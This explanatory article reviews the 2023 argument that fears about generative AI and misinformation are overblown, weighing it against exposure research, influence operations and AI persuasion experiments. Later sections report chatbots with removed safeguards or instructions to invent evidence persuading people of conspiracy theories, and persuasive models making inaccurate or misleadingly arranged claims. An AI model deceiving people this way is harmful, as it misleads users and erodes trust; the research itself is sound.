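# "Misinformation reloaded?": the argument that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown

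## What did Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in 2023?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, and it became widely known after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, journalists and AI researchers were predicting that cheap machine-made falsehoods would damage elections and leave people unable to tell what was true. *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), a commentary by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argued that these fears were overblown and that the effects would be modest at most. In their view, misinformation is held back by people's appetite for it and their limited attention, rather than by the cost of producing it.

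Simon was a communication researcher finishing a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute, Altay a psychologist at the University of Zurich, and Mercier a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris. All three had already written sceptically about related fears. Simon had questioned the claims of political data firms, Altay had studied why people overrate the threat of misinformation, and Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. *Misinformation reloaded?* is a peer-reviewed paper that applies existing research from communication studies, cognitive science and political science to generative AI, which had then been in mass use for less than a year. It reports no new experiment.

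### The warnings and the four fears

The commentary opens with some of the warnings it responds to. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had said as he left Google in May 2023 that people would "not be able to know what is true anymore". The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa had spoken of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Others gave similar warnings, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted in June 2023 that the 2024 elections would be "a mess", according to The New Republic.

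Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (July 2023) gives some of the reasoning behind such predictions. Kate Starbird, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, said that generative AI writes plausible text with little regard for accuracy and makes disinformation campaigns extremely cheap, including messages tailored to particular audiences. She added that manipulators might "poison" the systems by planting material in what they learn from. In the month the commentary appeared, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner warned in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) that generative AI could flood the media, the internet and even personal correspondence.

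Simon, Altay and Mercier sorted the warnings into four fears:

| Fear | How generative AI would bring it about | Feared result |
|---|---|---|
| More misinformation | Anyone can produce false content at scale for little or no money | Falsehoods drown out factual content or sow confusion |
| Better misinformation | False content becomes more plausible and harder to debunk | More people believe it, or people lose trust in news of every kind |
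| Personalised misinformation | False content fits each user's tastes and preferences | More people believe it |
| Accidental errors | Chatbots give honest users plausible but wrong answers | Users believe the errors and may pass them on |

Simon, Altay and Mercier replied to the fears about quantity, quality and personalisation, but left aside accidental errors, such as a chatbot's wrong answer to a user's question. They said these mistakes change too much from one version to the next (GPT-4 avoided many that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made), and they saw no clear route by which a wrong answer given to a well-meaning user would spread far enough to threaten society. They did expect some people with low online literacy to fall for such errors, and they worried about newsrooms that failed to control their own use of AI. Leaving out accidental errors narrows their thesis a good deal, to false content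 that one person makes and another comes across.

### The quantity argument, step by step

The argument about quantity turns on two terms. Supply is how much misinformation is available, and at what cost. Demand is how much people seek out, accept and share it, usually because it fits what they already believe. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Extra supply makes misinformation spread further only if supply was scarce or if some demand was going unmet.
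2. Supply was not scarce. Falsehoods cost very little to make before generative AI, they rarely sit behind a paywall, and a large number of misleading posts already go unnoticed.
3. Demand was not going unmet. People have made up false stories throughout history and are free to spread them, so few can be looking for misinformation that they cannot find.
4. Content has no effect until someone sees it. What counts is its reach, meaning how many people actually see it, as opposed to its merely existing.
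5. Attention is finite, so only so many things can go viral, and generative AI does not raise that number.
6. Generative AI is also unlikely to make people want more misinformation.
7. Extra supply will therefore change little in what people see.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that the particular content of a falsehood matters less than the broad narrative behind it, which supports their claim that demand was already met. Someone who is sure that an election was stolen does not need a specific forged video, because an old photograph of a ballot box with a new caption, or even a bare assertion, will do. On this view, a new AI fake mostly competes with older falsehoods for the same believers.

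Finite attention supports the argument less than its place in it suggests, because it limits how much people look at but not what share of that is false. A flood of fakes could push out real news while total viewing stayed the same, which is what people who talk of "flooding" fear. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that demand keeps the share steady, because most people go on using the mainstream outlets they already use, and a small, partisan and distrustful minority already finds all the misinformation it wants. Their argument therefore depends heavily on demand, and in particular on the assumption that generative AI will not increase it, which they stated in half a sentence without a citation.

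Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about higher-quality misinformation were overblown because software such as Photoshop had long let deceivers make convincing fakes, most people would never see the improved falsehoods, and reliable outlets could use the same tools to improve their own work. They also argued that generative AI lowers the cost of writing tailored messages but not of delivering them, and that microtargeting, the use of data about people's traits or interests to send them different messages, had mostly shown small effects in politics.

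### A panic, with some admitted limits

Simon, Altay and Mercier also tried to explain why so many informed people held these fears. They saw the fears as part of a long history of moral panics about new technologies, and suggested that the mistaken belief that other people are gullible sustains such panics. Psychologists call part of this the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media sway others more than oneself.

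Simon, Altay and Mercier also pointed out that photography and film had always allowed manipulation, and that journalism had adapted to both. Fact-checkers in 2023 struggled more with cheap fakes than with deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video of a person or event, made or altered with AI. Cheap fakes are misleading media made without AI, for example by cropping or mislabeling real footage.

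They thought the alarm could itself do harm by lowering trust in accurate news and drawing attention away from other harms of generative AI, such as scams and fake pornography of real women. Their argument had some political relevance because the British government was about to host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown* (2023), reported Simon's view that moral panics should not drive the debate on regulation.

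Calling the fears a panic is weak evidence that they are overblown, because people can hold a belief for poor reasons and still be right. Societies coped with photography, but that is thin support for a forecast about software that can hold a conversation. The case against the fears has to rest on the claims about demand, attention and persuasion, and the talk of panic is useful only if those claims are sound.

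Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media, and that they could not rule out greater harm, or greater benefit, elsewhere. They did not oppose regulation. They credited the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and wanted those professions strengthened. They also saw a use for norms on disclosing AI content, technical tools for tracing an image's origin, and teaching media literacy. Their optimism is conditional, because a country whose press and expert bodies are failing loses part of the protection they describe.

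Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote in a footnote that chatbots posing as real people might form relationships with social media users at scale and then begin feeding them misinformation. They called the idea "entirely speculative at the moment" and did not discuss it further. The quantity argument hardly applies to this case, because a chatbot that someone already talks to every day does not have to compete for attention in a crowded feed, and the person need not have been looking for falsehoods.

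### Two other positions from 2023

Nine months before the commentary, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory had taken the risk from cheaply produced content much more seriously. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) studied coordinated and usually concealed efforts by states or groups to shape opinion. Drawing on a workshop with 30 experts, they judged with high confidence that language models, which are generative AI systems that write text, would be useful to propagandists. Lower costs could attract new actors, including propaganda-for-hire firms. Campaigns would be easier to expand, and operators could write convincingly for people whose language and culture they barely knew.

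They also predicted that campaigns would become harder to discover. Investigators often catch an operation because its accounts repeat the same text, but a language model can word every post differently. An operation that escapes discovery keeps its accounts and therefore its reach, so better text could loosen the constraint on reach that Simon, Altay and Mercier relied on, as well as reduce production costs. Simon, Altay and Mercier do not consider this possibility in their commentary.

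Even so, Goldstein and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content is a threat only if it reaches and influences real people, and that measures to limit supply are partial solutions while demand stays the same. They describe demand a little differently from the commentary. In their account, people want information that is easy to get and serves their goals, and seldom seek falsehoods for their own sake. But checking facts takes effort, and sharing a juicy falsehood can entertain friends or win status within a political camp. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because Goldstein and colleagues focus on what changes for propagandists and the commentary focuses on what changes for the public. Influence operations could multiply without changing public opinion much.

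The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan took a position closer to that of Simon, Altay and Mercier in their June 2023 essay *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. They argued that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does not lower the cost of distribution. In their summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they wrote that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". They were more worried about fake intimate images and voice-cloning scams, which do harm without a large audience.

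Their main example was a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic in 2023 and affected the stock market. The image was poor, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and the local fire department soon debunked it. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that it spread because the account that posted it had a blue verification badge and looked like a news organisation, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers passed it on. An old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect.

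The commentary cites this essay with approval, but limited distribution and limited demand are different constraints on misinformation. If distribution is the main constraint, anyone who can cheaply reach a large audience can spread a falsehood that nobody was looking for. If demand is the main constraint, such a falsehood should mostly fail to spread. The Pentagon image spread among people who had not been searching for it. This is a single case with a short-lived effect, but it fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account better than it fits the claim about demand.

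### From four fears to six

Simon and Altay returned to the argument in the election year of 2024 with a piece in MIT Technology Review, arguing that attempts to influence elections with AI had so far had little success. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University then invited them to join its project on AI and democratic freedoms, and they expanded the piece into a long paper. Mercier did not co-author the paper, but Simon and Altay credit him in the acknowledgements with helping to shape its central ideas.

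Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published that July, considered only elections in broadly democratic countries. They wanted to compare the predictions with what had happened in 2023 and 2024, explain why the debate leaned towards alarm, and ask what harm the alarm might do. One of the main harms they listed was neglect of older threats to elections, such as keeping citizens from voting and intimidating election officials.

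Simon and Altay returned to the diagnosis of panic and developed it more fully, using the psychologist Amy Orben's phrase "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". They argued that AI companies profit when their products sound powerful, and that bold claims win attention and funding. They acknowledged that some of the alarm came from people with hard experience of failing democracies, and that the warnings may have helped prevent the predicted harms. That possibility makes the forecast harder to assess, because an election without those harms could mean that the fears were wrong or that people acted on them.

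They also restated the quantity argument. AI misinformation can do damage only if AI boosts false content more than reliable content, and the false content then reaches people and persuades them. Simon and Altay assumed the boost to false content for the sake of argument and concluded that the main bottleneck was reaching people. But they admitted that AI content could have a stronger impact in "data voids", where few other messages circulate.

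The list of fears now had six entries. The original three, quantity, quality and personalisation, were widened to cover all kinds of persuasive information. The first new fear was that voters would ask chatbots about elections and get wrong or one-sided answers. The 2023 paper had set accidental errors aside. The second was that realistic fakes would make people doubt genuine material and let politicians dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The 2023 paper had given this one paragraph, under quality. The third was that people would form lasting relationships with AI systems, which could then persuade or mislead them. This had been a footnote in 2023 and was now a section several pages long, in which Simon and Altay argued that AI companions would face the same cognitive, social and institutional checks as any other source of influence.

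## Does demand really limit how much misinformation people see?

The quantity argument depends on two claims. One is that most people see very little misinformation. The other is that those who see a lot went looking for it, so a larger supply would not change much for anyone. Researchers have good evidence of low exposure, at least in the United States and Western Europe before generative AI, but it is harder to show that demand is the reason.

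### What people saw before generative AI

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, combined data on what Americans watched on television and looked at on computers and phones from January 2016 to December 2018. The data came from commercial panels, groups of people whose viewing and browsing a measurement firm records. The television panel alone had about 100,000 members. They counted as fake news any time spent on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as sources of fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan news. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media of all kinds, of which 0.15%, or roughly 40 seconds, went to fake news.

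The percentage is so small partly because the total includes dramas, sport and games. As a share of news alone, fake news came to about 1%. The method counted every minute on a partisan site such as Breitbart as fake news, whether or not the article was false, but it missed false posts that don't link to a listed site and falsehoods in generally reliable outlets.

Television also lowers the average, and much of the worry is about social media. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and followed them from August to early December 2016. About 5% of the political links in these people's feeds came from fake news sources, but 1% of the accounts received 80% of those links. Only 0.1%, or about 16 accounts, posted nearly 80% of the fake news links that the panel shared.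 Without the most extreme accounts, the average share of fake news in people's feeds fell to 1.18%. The researchers knew what was posted by the accounts each person followed, but not what the person read. If people saw one post in twenty, the average panel member saw about ten links to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed this research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and found a similar pattern elsewhere. Untrustworthy websites made up 0.1% to 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. In one study, fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content tracked.

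All these figures predate ChatGPT. They describe the starting conditions for the quantity argument, but cannot by themselves show what happens when the supply of misinformation grows.

### Is demand the reason?

Some of the evidence that Budak and colleagues reviewed does separate supply from demand. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, technology companies cut off Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because people moved to similar sites. On YouTube, Americans who watched extremist channels were more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other fringe sites. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist videos. When researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users from a feed ranked by algorithm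 to a chronological one, they saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

The Parler case comes closest to testing whether demand limits consumption, since consumption stayed the same when supply fell. But Parler was just one of many sources, and much of the YouTube evidence is about extremism, which only partly overlaps with misinformation.

*Misinformation reloaded?* notes that conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, yet are more popular in more corrupt countries. This fits the claim that demand matters. It also suggests that demand can change, because a government can become more corrupt, and people whose officials are corrupt have better reasons to suspect a conspiracy.

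The work of journalists and fact-checkers, which the 2023 commentary credited, may also keep exposure low. Budak and colleagues likewise thought the problem might have been worse before Facebook and YouTube changed their practices. If moderation accounts for part of the low exposure, AI text that moderators find harder to detect could increase exposure even if public demand stayed the same. The risk is probably greater where there is less moderation. In 2020, Facebook spent only 13% of its hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content on countries other than the United States, and Budak and colleagues expected people outside the US and Western Europe to see more such content.

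### The "20 to 100 times" comparison

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that because misinformation is rare, generative AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than it increased the appeal of reliable content to tip the scales towards misinformation. They cited *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier. The multiple does not appear in that paper's main text, but it follows from the assumption that between 1% and 5% of the news people see is misinformation.

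Suppose that 5 of every 100 news items people view are false. If AI makes true items 10% more appealing, people view 9.5 more of them. The 5 false items must then gain 190% to add the same number, which is 19 times the percentage gain of the true ones. The multiple depends entirely on the starting share:

| False items in every 100 | True items added by a 10% gain | Gain that false items need to match it | Multiple |
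|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 990% | 99 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 190% | 19 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90% | 9 |

The comparison's arithmetic is right, but it concerns net volume, the number of true items people view minus the number of false ones. In the 5% case, net volume breaks even when people view 14.5 false items instead of 5. That counts as no change, even though misinformation has nearly tripled and its share of the news has risen from 5% to 12%.

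The calculation also fits badly with the claim that attention is finite, because it lets total viewing grow from 100 items to 119. If people can view only 100, false items don't need a twentyfold or even a twofold advantage to take a larger share. Their appeal only has to grow by a larger percentage than that of true items.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier asked a different question, whether to put effort into fighting misinformation or into helping people accept reliable news. They simulated 1,000 people whose news was 5% misinformation, and who accepted 60% of the reliable items they saw and 30% of the false ones. The score was the number of true items accepted minus the number of false items accepted. They reported that ending all belief in misinformation would improve the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. Given their inputs, the figure should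 be nearer 1.6 points, which is still small, because ending belief in misinformation would remove 1.5 accepted false items per 100 items seen, while each extra point of acceptance would add 0.95 true ones.

The model counts every item equally, so it doesn't measure harm. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that it leaves out the possibility of a few extraordinarily damaging falsehoods. They replied that a true item could counter each false one, and accepting the true item would do as much good as accepting the false one did harm. This works only if the people who believe the falsehood accept the correction. The 2023 commentary gives a reason to doubt that they will. It argues that consumers of misinformation have access to good information and reject it.

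The commentary had also said that its authors knew of no argument for a massive imbalance between the benefits to misinformation and to reliable news. By 2025 Simon and Altay assumed that there was some imbalance. They reasoned that cheap, high-quality production would help producers of misinformation proportionally more, because newsrooms have reputations to protect and already have more money to spend on quality. They did not quantify the advantage, but argued that it need not matter much because the narrative matters more than the production quality. Without the assumption that both sides benefit equally, their case depends even more on the argument about demand.

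### A harmful minority and a misleading mainstream

Much of the opposing case comes from a wider dispute about misinformation that began before generative AI. In June 2024, Nature published the review by Budak and colleagues in the same issue as a comment with the opposite message. That comment, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2024), called the fight against misinformation warranted and urgent. A longer article by the same seven researchers, *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2025), rejected the claims that misinformation is too rare to be a concern and that it has no causal influence on important outcomes. One of the seven, the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, discussed the disagreement with Mercier on an Undark podcast, *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024).

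Low average exposure is poor evidence of low harm if the harm comes from a few people. A violent attack or a local outbreak of disease can happen even if most people believe nothing false. Budak and colleagues agreed and wanted platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they thought the risk of real-world harm was greatest.

Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that the committed minority who seek out misinformation already find all they want. This is reasonable, but it addresses only quantity. More persuasive falsehoods, or a chatbot that encouraged their beliefs, might still influence these people.

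Another objection is that the exposure studies mostly count visits and links to a list of bad websites, so they can miss misinformation in the broad sense, which includes accurate facts arranged to mislead. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tried to measure how much difference this makes. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how much particular claims about COVID-19 vaccines reduced the intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links on Facebook, and weighted each link's effect by its number of views.

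Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts, but they made up only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views, or about 8 million, according to MIT Sloan (2024). CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports estimates that flagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and that unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw one Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

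The estimates concern intentions and assume that people scrolling through Facebook respond as participants in an experiment do. Even so, a 46-fold difference leaves a lot of room for error. The result supports Simon, Altay and Mercier on the importance of reach, because the number of views mattered far more than how false a post was. It fits less well with their claim about demand, since tens of millions of people can hardly have been looking for anti-vaccine material when they came across a story from a major newspaper.

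Researchers disagree about whether such a story is misinformation at all. In an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the Budak review, said he did not find the label useful here, while Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the Ecker papers, said that people who define misinformation as fabricated news will not find much of it. The definition greatly changes the size of the overall problem, but it changes AI's part in it less. An editor can put an alarming headline on a true story without AI, and Simon and Altay made a similar point about politicians who use real crimes by individual immigrants to support false claims about immigrants in general.

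### Could more supply create more demand?

The quantity argument assumes that AI doesn't affect demand, but it might do so through repetition. People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, and those who come to believe a false story may then look for more like it. Simon and Altay replied that the effect of repetition on belief weakens or disappears when people distrust the source. They cited a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. That is reassuring about the general public, but it also suggests that a steady supply of false claims can strengthen belief among people who already trust the speaker.

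Acerbi, Altay and Mercier built a version of this worry into their model, so that each false item someone accepted made misinformation more common, and each true item did the same for reliable news. Misinformation took over only when its feedback was about 100 times as strong as that of reliable news, which they called highly unrealistic. The threshold is so high because true items initially outnumber false ones 19 to 1 and people in the model accept them twice as often. It would be lower in a community where most of the news was already false.

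Supply might also matter more in data voids, as Simon and Altay conceded. Someone who looks up a breaking event or an obscure local race may want the truth and find only false information. Simon and Altay still saw no clear reason why AI content would do better there than authentic content or older kinds of falsehood. Speed is one plausible reason, since a language model can produce dozens of articles on an empty topic before reporters begin to cover it. None of the exposure studies tests this, because they average over all topics.

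### What happened when a propaganda site adopted AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian influence operation before and after it began using AI. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American outlet, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. The operators sometimes published the model's notes about its instructions by mistake, which helped Wack and colleagues date the change.

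Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the operation began using AI, its daily output was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period, and its articles covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. AI may not account for all of the increase in output, because other things at the operation may have changed at the same time and output had dropped in the two months before the switch.

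The operation's output more than doubled with AI, although the quantity argument implies that AI should have added little, since copying an article already takes almost no effort. This is probably because copying works only with articles that already have the right slant, while a language model can add the slant to almost anything. Material that suited this operation was scarcer than misinformation in general.

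The study measured output and persuasiveness but did not establish whether more people read the site. It suggests that extra articles can be useful even if hardly anyone reads them. DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated that story on social media. Wack and colleagues thought that the many rewritten news articles probably made the site look genuine to anyone who followed a link to one of the invented stories.

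### Could AI make reach cheaper?

The yacht story reached a large audience because other people passed it on. Propagandists can also reach the audience of an established publication by placing stories in it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had placed nearly 100 fabricated stories in real outlets. Simon and Altay had argued that a flood of AI content should have limited influence as long as the outlets people trust do not use AI to mislead them, because an outlet caught doing so would lose its audience. But an editor can publish a fabrication unknowingly, and readers who have no interest in misinformation can then see it. The number of stories placed does not show how many people read or believed them.

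In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warned of networks of AI-controlled accounts that maintain separate personas, coordinate with one another and make an opinion look more widely held than it is. If such accounts win real followers, or lead a platform to promote their posts, then AI has lowered the cost of distributing misinformation as well as producing it.

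In the Twitter study from 2016, the median account among the heaviest sharers of fake news posted 71 times a day, and Grinberg and colleagues thought it likely that many of these accounts were partly automated. They noted that fully automated accounts may struggle to attract a human audience, whereas the partly automated ones were embedded in human social networks. An AI system that could hold a convincing conversation might attract that audience, and a few accounts supplied most of the fake news links that the panel shared. But people outside the small group of heavy consumers still saw little from fake news sources, so to reach them a swarm would have to do more than post often.

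When people ask a chatbot a question, a false answer can reach them without anyone having to distribute it. In a 2024 survey by Ejaz and colleagues, which Simon and Altay cite, 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, and 27% trusted it for that purpose. Those figures are old for a technology that has spread so quickly, and Simon and Altay expected trust to grow as the systems became more accurate. If it does, people who were sincerely looking for information will have good reason to believe the false answers they get.

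## Can AI make falsehoods more convincing?

Even if people see no more misinformation than before, AI could do harm by making the misinformation they see more persuasive. Since 2023, researchers have tested AI persuasion on roughly 100,000 people, mostly through conversations with chatbots, which *Misinformation reloaded?* left aside.

### More realistic fakes

Simon, Altay and Mercier accepted that AI could give a false text the right tone and scientific-looking references, and that such features affect how credible people find a source. They doubted that this would change much, because producers of misinformation could already polish their work and often chose not to. Polish can conflict with other goals, such as making a post easy to read or a video look authentic.

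Simon and Altay thought crude fakes were good enough for people who already like the story, and in 2025 they added that the source matters more than the realism. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video without doing much for the reputation of the person who posts it. They conceded that propagandists may give up crude fakes once a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make. They left open whether the results would persuade more people.

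Readers found the AI-written articles from the Russian operation behind DC Weekly about as persuasive as its copied ones, which fits the argument of "Misinformation reloaded?" But that argument assumes that people can tell who the source is. The fake Pentagon image spread from an account that looked like a news organisation, and cloning a trusted person's voice makes a message seem to come from that person.

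### Tailored messages

Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that microtargeting has small effects, that reaching people costs money, and that AI systems had no direct information about their users. The last point was out of date by 2025, when ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could remember users' preferences, and language models could guess people's location and occupation from their public posts. Simon and Altay acknowledged this, but thought AI companies were unlikely to let campaigns use such data. They added that people dislike heavily tailored messages, and that campaigns rarely use all the targeting they already have.

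Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive when the data are available. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant, such as age and party, and had it write a short message on one of four political issues. The participants came from an American online panel that leaned liberal. Averaged across the issues, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and a generic message by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong person still moved opinion by 3.12 points. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not reliably make its messages more persuasive. One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offered is that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of each group.

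In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political ads are more persuasive when tailored to personality. But Simon and Altay point out that such studies ask participants to rate how persuasive a message is, and people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. Studies that measure opinion before and after exposure find much smaller effects.

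*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, gives the most precise estimate of how much personalisation adds to persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. To personalise the arguments, some models received the participant's views in advance and others were trained on personal data. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. The effect is real, and personalisation is cheap enough that campaigns may want it anyway, but the 2023 forecast on this point has held up well.

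### Why conversation is a harder case

Much of the 2023 argument was about messages that people read or watch, but a chatbot can also respond to their objections. It needs less purchased data because people tell it what they think. Its users are also already paying attention.

In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage was 52% with the larger GPT-4.5. The gain was about three percentage points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the British experiments were larger and could detect smaller differences.

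Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded more people.

Automated checks, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as true. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers estimated that a model combining every persuasive setting would shift opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

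Lying does not seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims, though listeners still hear them.

Chatbots can also change voters' views of candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, published in Nature. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. It slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred its candidate and had a larger effect on those who opposed them. The team found similar effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models were told to be fact-based, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made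 more inaccurate claims in all three countries. These effects occurred even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

By 2026, AI could beat expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held almost 19,000 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Relative to a chat about a non-political topic, AI moved participants' opinions on British policy by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its advantage over them disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37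 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But someone trying to swing an election needs the effect to last only until polling day.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Persuading someone to support a policy differs from making them believe a falsehood. Mercier has long argued that people are good at rejecting weak arguments, which should make it harder to convince them of false claims than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a study first released in January 2026 and since extended to 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their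 belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
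| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, the false side had no clear disadvantage unless the researchers imposed one. About nine in ten of the theories were false, as were many of the claims the models made to support them: 41% of Claude's, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. A fourth recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. How well AI promotes falsehoods therefore depends partly on its developers' choices.

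Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at misleading people, partly because it sometimes ended up debunking the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining effect came largely from true facts selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

Corrections worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. But conditions were close to ideal, because every participant received the correction immediately and it was based on a full transcript. Outside a laboratory, fact-checkers don't see private conversations, and people who have been misled may have no reason to look for a correction. The study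 also didn't follow participants over time, so it doesn't show how long the false belief would have lasted without a correction.

The results on sharing support the sceptics more. When a chatbot argued against a theory, the share of participants who said they would post in its favour fell by 24 points. When it argued for the theory, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and even that rise could be due to chance. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would limit how far an AI-induced belief spreads. That caution would do less to limit harm from private decisions, such as how to vote or whether to get vaccinated.

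### Who would sit through the conversation?

Simon and Altay's main reply in 2025 was that political messages have to compete for people's attention. Persuasion experiments remove that competition through forced exposure, in which researchers pay or require participants to attend to a message they might otherwise ignore. Conversations in the 2025 British experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubted that many people would keep up such discussions outside a survey. Still, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, and they stayed for seven on average.

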